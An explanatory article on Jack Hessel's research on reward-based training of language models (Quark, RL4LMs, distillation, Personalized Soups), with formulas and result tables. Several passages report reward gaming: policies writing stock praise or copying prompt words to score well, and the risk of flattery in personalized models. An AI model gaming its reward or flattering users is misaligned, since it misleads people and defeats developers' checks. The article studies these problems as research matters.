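# Jack Hessel on reinforcement learning, personalized alignment and evaluation of language models

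## Jack Hessel's career and the ideas behind his research

Jack Hessel is a natural language processing researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. Most of his papers date from earlier jobs at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, and the startup Samaya AI. These papers cover training language models with rewards, fitting a model to one person's preferences, open models and data, and tests of what models understand. The best known is probably a study of whether models understand the jokes in New Yorker cartoons, which won a best paper award at a leading language-processing conference in 2023.

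### Career

Hessel earned a B.A. in computer science and mathematics/statistics from Carleton College in 2014 and went straight to a PhD at Cornell University, where Lillian Lee advised him. His December 2023 CV lists summer internships at Twitter, Facebook and Google Research (twice), and a position as a visiting instructor at Carleton in spring 2019. He finished his PhD in August 2020 with the thesis "Learning from Multimodal Web Data". Multimodal data combine text with images, video or sound.

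He joined AI2 that October as a postdoc, hosted by the computer scientist Yejin Choi, and became a research scientist there in July 2021. In October 2023 he moved to Samaya AI as part of its founding team. Samaya describes its product as AI for expert knowledge work, and argues that making general-purpose language models bigger will not alone produce such a system.

On August 20, 2025, Hessel announced on Bluesky that he had left Samaya a few weeks earlier and would start at Anthropic the next month. A copy of his homepage from March 2026 still lists Anthropic as his employer.

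### Training a language model

Much of the work on rewards concerns the last stage of training, which is hard to understand without knowing the earlier stages. For example, a home baker might type, "My bread didn't rise. What went wrong?"

A language model is first trained to predict text. Software splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model to lower the loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the token that did come next. If a recipe reads "the dough did not rise", a model that gave "rise" a probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.51 at that position, and one that gave it 0.1 has a loss of 2.3. To write text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats.

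This training doesn't make the model answer the baker. On a web forum, one complaint often follows another, so the model may well continue with "Also, my crust is too hard." Instruction tuning addresses this by training the model further, with the same loss, on examples of requests with good answers.

Good answers are expensive to write, though, and people find it easier to compare two answers than to compose the ideal one. Say answer A tells the baker to stir some yeast into warm sugared water and buy a new packet if it doesn't foam, while answer B says that bread can fail for many reasons. Most people choose A. From many such choices a reward model learns to give each answer a number, the reward $r$, so that the gap between two rewards predicts the choice:

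$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A gets 2 and B gets 0.5, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 82%.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those numbers to train the language model, which is called the policy in this setting. The policy writes its own answers to the baker and the reward model scores them, so nobody has to supply the perfect answer. An update then raises the probability of the tokens in answers that scored better than expected and lowers it for the tokens in the others.

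Large updates can ruin a model that was working, so proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for this stage, limits how far each update moves the policy. It compares a token's new probability with its probability when the policy generated the answer, and does not reward changes beyond a set range, often 20%. If "yeast" had a probability of 0.30 in an answer that scored well, raising it past 0.36 brings no further reward until the policy has generated new answers.

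PPO limits single steps, but many small steps can still carry the policy a long way, and the reward model is only an estimate of what people like. Suppose the people who compared answers had a weakness for cheerfulness, and the reward model came to give extra points for opening with "Great question!" Unchecked training would soon produce a policy that opens every answer that way. The usual remedy is a KL penalty, a cost for drifting from the original model. Training then raises

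$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the request, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the policy, $\pi_0$ the model before reinforcement learning and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. (Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, hence "KL".) If the policy now opens with "Great" half the time and the original did so once in 200 answers, the logarithm is 4.6 for that token. With $\beta$ at 0.1 the habit costs 0.46 points of reward, so it pays only if the reward model hands out more than that for it.

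The penalty keeps the policy close to the original model, but it can't correct a bad reward. It also doesn't account for differences between bakers, such as a beginner who wants the yeast test explained and a professional who wants one line. Hessel co-wrote Quark and RL4LMs, which are about how to optimize a reward, and Personalized Soups, which is about whose preferences the reward should express.

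### Images, video and online communities

His earlier research at Cornell, which had little to do with rewards, examined what people post online and how others react. *Cats and Captions vs. Creators and the Clock* (2017), with Lee and David Mimno, compared how well a post's content and its context predict its popularity. *Something's Brewing!* (2019), with Lee, used the early discussion of a post to predict whether it would cause controversy. The Google internships led to two papers on video and language with Bo Pang, Zhenhai Zhu and Radu Soricut. The first combined speech recognition with visual features to caption instructional videos, and the second covered a wider range of YouTube videos.

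At AI2, Hessel and his colleagues used web video to train larger models. *MERLOT* (Zellers, Lu, Hessel and colleagues, 2021) used YouTube videos to teach a model "script knowledge", a grasp of how everyday events usually unfold. *MERLOT Reserve* (Zellers, Lu and colleagues, 2022) added sound to vision and language. *CHAMPAGNE* (2023), led by Seungju Han, used web videos as a source of real-world conversation. Web video is appealing as training data because it already pairs speech with pictures, so researchers don't have to pay for labels.

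### Distillation

The second strand gets its training data from other models. Distillation means training a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. In its classic form the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities over a short list of labels. That breaks down for free text, because the number of possible strings is astronomically large. West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, with Hessel as third author, replaced the sum over all strings with samples:

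$$H(P_t, P_s) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_t}\left[-\log P_s(y)\right]$$

Here $P_t$ is the teacher's distribution and $P_s$ is the student's. The teacher generates text, and the student trains on it with the same $-\log p$ loss as any language model. This works even when the teacher's full probabilities are unavailable, as GPT-3's were. Because the knowledge is transferred as readable text, people can inspect it and discard what is wrong.

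The knowledge was everyday cause and effect, in the format of a resource called ATOMIC. Each entry is a triple that links an event to an inference through a relation, such as "X starts running, *so X* gets in shape." The researchers showed GPT-3 ten events at a time, drawn from a pool of 100 good ones, and collected 165,000 new events. A smaller version of GPT-3 then wrote ten inferences for each event under each of seven relations. After the researchers removed duplicates and broken entries, they had 6.46 million triples, at an estimated cost of \$6,000. The human-written ATOMIC has about 609,000 triples for the same relations, and West and colleagues put its cost at roughly \$40,000.

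GPT-3 made mistakes, so Hessel and his coauthors added a critic, a classifier trained on human judgements to label each triple correct (1) or not (0). Multiplying GPT-3's probability for each triple by this label removes the triples labelled 0. The filtered corpus was smaller, but the student model trained on it was better. Even the student trained on the unfiltered corpus beat GPT-3 at this one task, though it was about a hundred times smaller.

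The critic is similar to a reward model, since both learn from human judgments of machine-written text. But the critic is used to filter the corpus before the student trains on it. A policy trained with RLHF keeps generating new answers and can drift towards whatever the reward model overrates. The student has much less opportunity to drift this way because its corpus is fixed.

West and colleagues report that their corpus beat the human one on quantity, quality and diversity. The diversity claim holds in absolute numbers but not as a share. After they removed triples that overlapped heavily in wording, 4.38 million machine-written ones were left against 560,000 human ones, but that was about two thirds of the machine corpus and more than nine tenths of the human one. GPT-3 was good at generating situations but rather repetitive about emotions. For the relation that describes how X feels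 afterwards, over a million machine-written triples contain only about 2,000 distinct inferences, while people produced some 12,000 in a set one sixteenth the size.

Hessel used the recipe in several later papers, according to the publication list on *Jack Hessel's Homepage*. *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2023), led by Liunian Harold Li, applied it to step-by-step reasoning in small models. SODA (2023), led by Hyunwoo Kim, distilled a million-scale set of dialogues and won an outstanding paper award. *Localized Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (2023), led by Jae Sung Park, applied the idea to commonsense about images. A related study by Sarah Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2022) examined how people and a model can produce written explanations together.

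### Search at Samaya

Hessel's work at Samaya again used machine-written data with a filter, this time for search. A conventional search model scores how similar a passage is to a query and can't follow an instruction such as "leave out films with a co-director". In *Promptriever* (2024), Weller, Van Durme and colleagues, with Hessel as last author, trained one that can. They had a language model write an instruction for each of roughly 490,000 queries, and then had GPT-4o write passages that fit the query but violate the instruction. Those passages are key because a model trained without them could ignore every instruction without being penalized, and in a test, models trained without them did so. On a scale where 0 means that instructions have no effect and 100 means perfect compliance, the new model scored +11.2, compared with −3.1 for a comparable model. Ordinary search quality stayed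 about the same.

In *Lost in the Maze*, Yen, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied agents that search the web over many steps and collect more text than they can handle well. Their system, SLIM, first fetches only titles, addresses and snippets, opens pages that look promising, and periodically replaces the whole history with a summary. With OpenAI's o3 model, it scored 56% on a 300-question sample from BrowseComp, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) of hard web searches. This was 8 points above the best open-source rival, with far fewer searches and page visits. With the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, however, SLIM cost more per question than the rival system Search-o1 (12.5 cents against 4.4), though it also scored higher (20% against 6%).

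### Papers, talks and posts

The public record on Hessel is mainly joint papers. The csauthors bibliography *Jack Hessel* lists at least 62 publications from 2013 to 2025, and every paper in the dblp bibliography of the same name has at least one co-author. The most recent paper, *Lost in the Maze*, gives his affiliation as Samaya. No Anthropic paper appears to name him so far.

A paper's claims belong jointly to everyone who signed it, so only what Hessel has said or written in his own name can be taken as his view. Forty-three people signed the paper on the open language model OLMo, for example, and a sentence in it is not evidence of what any one of them believes. The sources for his own views are some interviews, mostly about the New Yorker study, along with talks and short posts. The talk titles suggest a position. In 2022 and 2023 he gave several versions of "The Case for Reasoning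 Beyond Recognition", and one talk called "Recognition isn't enough for image captioning". In *Jack Hessel's Homepage*, he picks three papers as representative of his work, none of them about reinforcement learning: the New Yorker study, a 2020 paper with Lee on whether multimodal models really combine their inputs, and *MERLOT*.

In his one substantial post on that subject, from December 2024, Hessel wrote that he was not an "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) person, but that he found two methods "quite promising for problems with easily verified solutions", such as some mathematics and coding. One was reinforcement learning with process reward models, which score the steps of a solution as well as its result. The other was using more computation when the model answers. He also posted practical advice in those weeks, warning that powerful models for re-ordering search results generalize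 poorly as the list gets longer, and recommending short custom output formats where speed matters. He reposted many things as well, including an essay from the same month on o3 and abstract reasoning. He presumably thought these worth sharing, but did not necessarily agree with them.

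## Training language models with rewards: Quark and RL4LMs

Some faults in a model's writing are easier to score than to correct by example. A classifier can quickly rate a paragraph for rudeness, but it is hard to collect polite paragraphs on everything people write about, and a model trained on them may lose other abilities. The rating alone doesn't show which word to change, because the classifier scores whole texts. PPO can learn from such scores, but it has many settings to tune and usually trains a second model to predict the expected reward, which can double the number of parameters in training. Hessel's two main papers on the subject, both from 2022, aim for simpler or more stable methods.

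### Quark

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck, Hessel and colleagues, 2022) uses ordinary next-token training to teach a language model from rewards. The model first continues a large set of prompts, and a reward function scores each continuation. *Quark* sorts the continuations by score and divides them into K groups of equal size, called quantiles. It then puts a special token in front of each prompt to mark its continuation's group, from $r_1$ for the worst to $r_K$ for the best. By training on these labelled texts, the model learns what kind of writing follows each token. It then writes new continuations with $r_K$ in front of the prompts, these join the pool, and the cycle repeats. After training, every prompt is given $r_K$.

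Suppose K is 5, the prompt is "The new neighbor is", and the reward runs from 0 (toxic) to 1 (harmless). The scores here are invented.

| Continuation | Score | Token in round 1 | Token in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a kind and thoughtful man" | 0.98 | $r_5$ | $r_5$ |
| "quiet, as far as I know" | 0.90 | $r_4$ | $r_3$ |
| "a bit of a bore" | 0.55 | $r_3$ | $r_2$ |
| "an annoying loudmouth" | 0.25 | $r_2$ | $r_1$ |
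| "a complete idiot" | 0.05 | $r_1$ | $r_1$ |

In round 2 the model, prompted with $r_5$, adds five texts that score 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.60. Each group now holds two of the ten texts, and the quiet neighbor sentence drops a group although it is as polite as before. The score needed for the top token therefore rises as the model improves. Only the order of the scores matters, not their scale. But if every text in the pool were rude, the least rude would still get the top token.

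Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{k}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}^k}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, r_k) - \beta \sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x, r_k)\big)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}^k$ is the $k$-th quantile (all K are equally likely), $p_0$ the original model and $p_\theta$ the one in training. The first term is the usual likelihood, with one more token in the prompt. Even "a complete idiot" is a training text, but only behind $r_1$.

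The second term is a KL penalty. The version usually used with PPO is computed only from the token the policy sampled. Quark computes the divergence exactly, by comparing the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position. It also weights the comparison by the original model's probabilities, so it mainly penalizes the new model for abandoning words that the original would have used. If the original splits evenly between two words and the new model splits them 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.51. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the value for the toxicity experiments, the penalty is 0.026.

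### The toxicity test

The main experiment used GPT-2 large and RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to lead to offensive continuations. The reward came from the Perspective API, a Google service that rates comments for toxicity. After training on 85,000 prompts, each model generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic test prompts. "Average maximum toxicity" is the toxicity score of the most toxic of the 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is according to a larger GPT-2 model, and lower values suggest more fluent writing.

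| Model | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.31 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.41 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.27 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.47 |

DExperts, the best of the earlier methods at reducing toxicity, steers the model with two helper models as it generates text, which makes the text much less fluent. Quark lost little fluency. It reduced toxicity about as well on story prompts from a different dataset, where its average maximum toxicity was 0.193, compared with 0.234 for PPO.

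Lu and colleagues also tried training on the best quantile alone. Compared with training on all the quantiles, this lowered toxicity on the validation prompts from 0.194 to 0.115, but it raised perplexity from 12.7 to 21.9 and reduced the share of distinct two-word sequences from 0.79 to 0.43. They suspect that the model overfitted to the top texts. Removing the KL penalty did much less harm, with toxicity at 0.192 and perplexity at 13.3. In this experiment, training on all the quantiles seems to have done more than the penalty to preserve the quality of the writing.

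The comparison with PPO is less secure than it looks in the table, because the Perspective API both supplied the reward and scored the results. A model that had learned which toxic text the API misses would score well on this test. Human ratings provide a check. Lu and colleagues write that people found Quark less toxic than every baseline, but their figures for the ordinary test prompts show a tie with PPO, with raters calling each model less toxic in 12% of comparisons. Quark also tied 12–12 with DAPT, which simply trains GPT-2 further on non-toxic text and has an average maximum toxicity of 0.428.

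One reason may be that raters saw randomly chosen continuations, most of them probably harmless whichever model wrote them, while the automatic measure is based on the worst of 25. On the story prompts, raters favored Quark over PPO by 15% to 8%. On the ordinary prompts, they also found it more fluent (28% to 18%) and more on topic (22% to 14%). They rated it less toxic than the untrained GPT-2 by 21% to 7%. The human ratings therefore support the claim that Quark reduces toxicity and suggest that it writes better than PPO, but they don't show that it is less toxic than PPO on the main test. The researchers didn't train with enough random seeds for error bars, citing limited computing power, so the gap between 0.196 and 0.218 could be partly due to chance.

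The Quark paper describes its method as a way to encourage certain behavior, not guarantee it, and warns that the trained model inherits the API's social biases. The method also leaves the model with tokens that can prompt it to produce text like the worse groups. Developers can delete those tokens before release, which the paper says should reduce the problem but would not remove it.

### Repetition

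Quark did less well against repetition, a fault that researchers can penalize directly in the loss. A smaller GPT-2 tends to repeat itself when it always chooses the most probable next word. In one continuation of a Wikipedia article, an officer is promoted to lieutenant colonel every year from 1951 on. Unlikelihood training addresses this by lowering the probability of words that would repeat earlier text. Quark used the share of distinct word sequences in the generated text as its reward.

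Before training with either method, 69% of two-word sequences were repeats. Quark reduced this to 40%, unlikelihood training to 24%, and the two together to 19%. Human ratings of overall quality, out of 5, followed the same order: 1.96 at the start, 2.77 for Quark, 3.00 for unlikelihood and 3.87 for both. Real Wikipedia text got 4.07, but judging by the samples, the gap between it and the combined model looks larger than that. The reward did not measure whether the text made sense, and in the combined model's version of the same article, the officer dies in 1953 and marries in 1963.

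### RL4LMs and NLPO

In 2022 many researchers doubted that reinforcement learning was worth the trouble for language, since training was unstable and there were few shared tools. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), again including Hessel, responded in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* with a library and a benchmark. RL4LMs is an open-source library for training standard language models with any of four algorithms and a reward of the user's choice. GRUE is a benchmark of seven tasks: continuing a film review positively, writing a sentence from given words, summarizing news, describing a table, translating English into German, answering questions about stories, and chatting. Each task comes with reward functions, and the benchmark scores the results on several measures so that a model can't do well by exploiting one.

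The third is an algorithm, NLPO (natural language policy optimization). The researchers suspected that training is unstable because the policy has too many choices at each step, about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2. NLPO is PPO with most of those choices blocked. It keeps a second copy of the policy, and at each position it allows only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities, according to the copy, add up to at least $p$, usually 0.9. Suppose the copy continues "The film was" with "great" at 0.50, "good" at 0.30, "fine" at 0.12 and everything else at 0.08. The first three add up to 0.92, so NLPO allows those and masks the rest by setting their probability to zero. It refreshes the copy every few updates, so the mask reflects what the policy has recently learned about the task, while the KL penalty still ties the policy to the original model.

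The film-review task has the most detailed results. The model was the smallest GPT-2, a sentiment classifier supplied the reward, and people rated samples for sentiment and coherence. "Supervised" means training on positive reviews.

| Method | Sentiment (classifier, 0–1) | Perplexity | Sentiment (people) | Coherence (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.489 | 32.2 | 3.10 | 3.60 |
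| Supervised | 0.539 | 35.5 | 3.43 | 3.51 |
| PPO | 0.602 | 33.8 | 3.58 | 3.46 |
| NLPO | 0.611 | 33.8 | 3.61 | 3.49 |
| Supervised, then PPO | 0.626 | 35.0 | 3.64 | 3.45 |
| Supervised, then NLPO | 0.620 | 34.8 | 3.73 | 3.48 |
| PPO without KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 | 4.36 | 3.16 |
| NLPO without KL penalty | 0.858 | 41.4 | 4.41 | 3.16 |

Reinforcement learning beat supervised training on this task with less data. PPO scored 0.598 using a reward classifier trained on about 2,000 labelled reviews, while supervised training on 10,000 positive reviews scored only 0.539. NLPO's advantage over PPO is much less clear. The gap of 0.009 is smaller than the variation between runs, and the human ratings don't differ significantly ($p = 0.9$ for both sentiment and coherence). When both methods were applied after supervised training, people rated NLPO's reviews as slightly more positive ($p = 0.035$),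 but PPO's had higher classifier scores.

The benchmark results only partly support the abstract's statement that reinforcement learning is "generally better" than supervised training. In Ramamurthy and colleagues' tally of automatic scores, reinforcement learning alone beat supervised training on two of the seven tasks, film reviews and chat. Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning beat supervised training alone on six. Human ratings showed the same improvement on only three of the five tasks that people rated. The researchers suggest that on the other two, the policy may have gamed the automatic measures in ways that only people noticed. The tally lists NLPO as better than PPO on every task when both start from a supervised model, including film reviews, although NLPO's sentiment score there was slightly lower.

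The last two rows of the table show reward gaming. Without the KL penalty, the policy learned to write stock praise whatever the prompt. Given a sober paragraph on Ingmar Bergman's war film *Shame*, one version continued with "Great Movie! I highly recommend these movies!" and then repeated it. People still gave such text 3.16 for coherence, perhaps because they rated samples one at a time and didn't notice the same phrases recurring across them.

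When asked to write a sentence from given words, the policy learned to collect reward by copying the words from the prompt. Subtracting a point for copying didn't solve the problem, but starting from a supervised model did. The KL penalty can't help much when the original model is bad at the task, because it keeps the policy close to bad writing. On CIDEr, which measures overlap with human-written sentences, PPO alone scored 7.3 and NLPO alone 8.7, far below supervised training at 16.4. Supervised training followed by PPO scored 16.8, and supervised training followed by NLPO scored 16.6.

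All of those runs used METEOR, another overlap score, as the reward. For the same task, the researchers also tried a small version of RLHF, replacing METEOR with a reward model trained on 417 pairs of sentences. In a new round of comparisons, people preferred the resulting model 682 times to 587, a win rate of 54%. The gain was modest, but the reward model had very little training data.

### Captions and explanations

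Hessel and his colleagues also used rewards to connect models that had been trained separately. In *Multimodal Knowledge Alignment with Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Chung and colleagues (2022) left GPT-2 unchanged and used PPO to train ESPER, a small network that feeds it images. The reward came from CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits a picture. Without training on captioned pictures, ESPER scored 78.2 on CIDEr (here on a scale about ten times larger), against 63.6 for the best earlier method of this kind. To keep the system from producing nonsense that CLIP rated highly, the researchers added a KL penalty, a reward for probable text and a penalty for repetition.

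*Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* (Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) extended Quark to several rewards at once, with a separate token for each, to train a small model that explains its reasoning before it answers. In comparisons with a supervised model, people preferred only the new model's explanations in 67% to 83% of cases, depending on the dataset. An attempt to reward factual accuracy went wrong. Asked whether a snow leopard can swim, the model wrote "The snow leopard is a cat" twice, and when the researchers also rewarded variety, it began to leave explanations unfinished.

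### Rewards that a program can check

The rewards so far are all estimates of quality, but for some problems a program can check the answer. Hessel discussed these problems in a post on December 20, 2024, about process reward models and extra computation at answering time. He also mentioned ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. The next day he shared a post about GPT-4o reaching 50% on ARC through thousands of samples, and commented "Sample and verify go brr", where "go brr" is internet slang for brute force that works.

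He was right about the problems. A month later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, described a model called R1-Zero that learned to reason with rewards from simple rules, one for a correct final answer and one for the right format. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and a correct answer adds 1 to the reward, the adjusted reward is +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the model answered each question repeatedly and its most common answer was used, which supports Hessel's other point about computation at answering time.

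The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the first models to use this kind of training successfully, and reports that the whole industry soon made it a priority. Helen Toner explains in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that the method is attractive because it can be scaled up without anyone having to read each attempt.

The post was less accurate about the method, since R1-Zero had no process reward model, though DeepSeek had tried them early on. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, the team gave them up because individual reasoning steps are hard to define and hard to judge, and because the policy learned to exploit the reward model. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), by another group, presents a way to derive rewards for steps from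 the correctness of final answers, without labelling the steps by hand.

Reward gaming, the problem in the film-review example, was still a concern with a far larger model. *DeepSeek-R1* gives it as the reason for using no learned reward models in the training on reasoning. Rules can't measure general helpfulness, so the team used a reward model for that, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with it could lead to gaming.

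Rule-based rewards have gaps too. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning because nothing in its reward discouraged that. DeepSeek later added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced performance. Similarly, a program can pass every test and still fail on other inputs. Rules also need a known answer to check against, which largely limits them to easily checked mathematics and code, according to Meta's *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model*. For everything else, Meta proposes having a language model judge the answers, which brings back a learned reward.

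Judging by published methods, neither Quark nor NLPO seems to be used in current large-scale training, but some methods used there have similar ideas. Like Quark, GRPO uses no second model to predict rewards and grades texts against one another, although it compares answers to the same question while Quark ranks the whole pool. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model in its KL penalty with the latest policy every 400 steps, much as NLPO refreshes its mask. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since GRPO began as an attempt to make PPO simpler and less resource-intensive.

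## Personalized Soups, and open models and data

One reward can serve everybody on a mathematics problem because the right answer is the same for everybody. For most requests, people want different answers to the same question, as a professional baker and a beginner would. In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), with Hessel as fifth of nine authors, object that a single reward describes an average person. Standard RLHF in effect adds up what people generally like, such as informative, helpful and kind answers, so it can't accommodate people who want opposite things.

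Averaging can also exaggerate a majority. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, gives the example of 60% of annotators preferring direct answers and 40% preferring caveats. In the formula that reward models use, a 60% preference corresponds to a reward gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$. The policy that best balances reward against a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ then changes the original model's odds of a direct answer as follows:

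$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{0.41/\beta}$$

If a 60% majority prefers one answer, the original model was evenly split and $\beta$ is 0.1, the new odds of that answer are about 58 to 1, so the model gives it 98% of the time.

### One policy per preference

Jang and colleagues train a separate policy for each preference with PPO, and combine policies only when a user says which preferences matter. A policy consists of a long list of numbers, its parameters, and the method averages these position by position:

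$$\theta = w_1\theta_1 + w_2\theta_2 + \dots + w_n\theta_n, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n = 1$$

If a parameter is 0.30, 0.60 and −0.15 in three policies, merging them with equal weights sets it to the average, 0.25. The merge needs no further training. It helps that all the policies start from the same model and that training adjusts only a small set of added parameters (a technique called LoRA), since averaging unrelated networks usually produces nonsense.

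The experiments used three dimensions with two opposing options each.

| Dimension | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | An elementary school student can understand it | Only a PhD student in the field could understand it |
| Informativeness | Concise | Full background |
| Style | Friendly and funny | Unfriendly |

One choice from each row gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and six policies cover them all. Jang and colleagues then added two styles, sassy and sarcastic. That made 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 combinations, which they covered with eight policies by training only two new ones. With ten two-option dimensions, 20 policies would cover 1,024 combinations.

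The closest competitor to Soups in the paper is the "prompted multi-objective" baseline, a single policy that reads all three preferences in its prompt and trains on the average of three rewards. Jang and colleagues trained it on every combination of preferences and retrained it when they added the new styles. GPT-4 preferred Soups in 59% of decided comparisons across the 16 combinations. According to the paper, the training needed grows exponentially with the number of preferences for the baseline and linearly for Soups. This assumes that the baseline must be trained on every combination, but a model that reads preferences as text might handle some combinations it wasn't trained on.

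### A split result

The starting model was Tülu-7B, an open instruction-tuned model. GPT-4 served as the annotator for 10,000 prompts, choosing between two answers according to one stated preference at a time. The reward models also trained on comparisons with neutral and negative answers, because training only on pairs of good answers made PPO less robust.

For the test, the researchers picked 50 open-ended prompts and removed any wording that asked for a certain style. A judge compared two models' answers on each of the three preferences, scoring a win as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, and the sign of the total decided the winner. GPT-4 judged 400 cases for each pair of methods, and 24 crowdworkers judged 240. The table gives each method's average win rate against the other five.

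| Method | Judged by GPT-4 | Judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized Soups | 55.23% | 55.29% |
| Prompted multi-objective baseline | 52.49% | 58.70% |
| Imitating the answers GPT-4 chose | 52.99% | 52.20% |
| Preferences in the prompt, no training | 51.68% | 44.74% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.57% | 46.71% |
| Tülu-7B unchanged | 44.04% | 42.36% |

GPT-4 ranked Personalized Soups first, while people ranked the prompted baseline first. In direct comparisons between the two, Soups won 174 to 154 with GPT-4 as judge and lost 67 to 86 with people as judges. If the methods were equally good, gaps this large would still occur by chance more than one time in ten, so the experiment doesn't show which is better.

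The human averages are also uncertain because they don't match the win and loss counts in the paper's appendix. Those counts give 57.5% for imitation, 57.2% for the prompted baseline and 54.2% for Soups. This puts Soups third, although it still beats imitation head to head, 78 to 65. Both the reported averages and the counts support the more modest claim that merging separately trained policies beats prompting alone and ordinary RLHF at following several preferences at once.

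When GPT-4 judged which answers were better in general, ordinary RLHF did better than the personalized methods. Personalized Soups did about as well as the unchanged Tülu-7B, and prompting without training did much worse.

Several design choices probably make the trained methods look better than they are. GPT-4 both supplied the training labels and judged the results, much as the Perspective API did for Quark. The researchers also chose each policy's checkpoint by its average reward on the same 50 prompts they used for the test, which the untrained baselines couldn't benefit from. And they specified the preferences in advance and gave them to the judges, so nobody in the study had to work out what a user wants.

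The test didn't score accuracy either, and the sample answers suggest that it should have. When asked whether a banana is a fruit or a herb, most of the 16 merged models called it a fruit. The elementary, concise and sassy model answered that it was neither ("It is a plant! Duh!"). Its more informative counterpart added that the ancient Greeks and Romans sent love messages in bananas. A 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 makes such mistakes anyway, but a user's choice of tone shouldn't change the facts in the answer.

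### Newer methods

Later researchers have used both the method and its data as benchmarks. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that in 98% of the dataset's comparisons, at least 30% of the simulated users disagreed with the majority. The same was true of only 27% of comparisons in a set of real people's judgments of Reddit summaries. A majority vote matched each simulated user only 51% to 59% of the time. A single reward model does worst when users disagree this much, and the dataset was built to contain such disagreement, so gains measured on it may shrink with real users. Dong and colleagues also found that fitting reward models to individuals reduced performance on tests of safety and reasoning by up to 20%, though hardly at all on the Reddit data. They did not test merged policies.

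*Persona-judge* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) needs no training. It prompts one model with two different preferences; one version drafts tokens and the other accepts or rejects them. On the Soups prompts, reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness gave it an average score of 0.93, against 0.33 for Soups. Most of that gap comes from a single reward model, which gave Soups −0.72 for helpfulness. GPT-4's ratings were much closer, with win rates of 84% for helpfulness and 98% for harmlessness for Persona-judge, and 72% and 92% for Soups. Those rates put Soups near the top of the older methods.

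*Spectral Souping* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026), from Google, also uses one policy per preference but combines them differently. Its main version takes a weighted sum of the policies' scores for each possible next token, instead of averaging their parameters, and learns the weights from the user's choices between answers. In tests with simulated users, it beat Personalized Soups on general requests, image prompts and sleep coaching, even after the researchers tuned the Soups weights. On these tasks, it reached 83%, 88% and 72% of the performance of a model trained for the individual user.

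Learning the weights also reduces the need to declare preferences. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) learned the weights for merging parameters, using Rewarded Soups, a closely related method from 2023, as their baseline. They start from equal weights and update them with Bayes' rule after each choice, so a user who keeps picking the clearer story gets more of the policy trained for clarity. Ten choices already helped, and after 100, simulated users preferred the result to an equal-weight merge in 92% of decided comparisons for radiology summaries, 77% for image captions and 64% for stories.

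Merging still reduced quality. Against a model trained separately on the same 100 choices, the merged one won only 38%, 8% and 36% of the time on those three tasks. With 500 choices, it did as well or better on summaries and stories but won only 16% of the time on captions. Merging is therefore attractive mainly because it's cheap, since a company can reuse one set of policies for millions of people. But no weighting can supply a quality that none of the policies has learned.

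### Flattery and filter bubbles

A model that gives people what they prefer may tell them what they want to hear. Gârbacea lists the dangers as manipulation, filter bubbles and "value lock-in", in which a system makes someone so comfortable with their current values that they never revise them.

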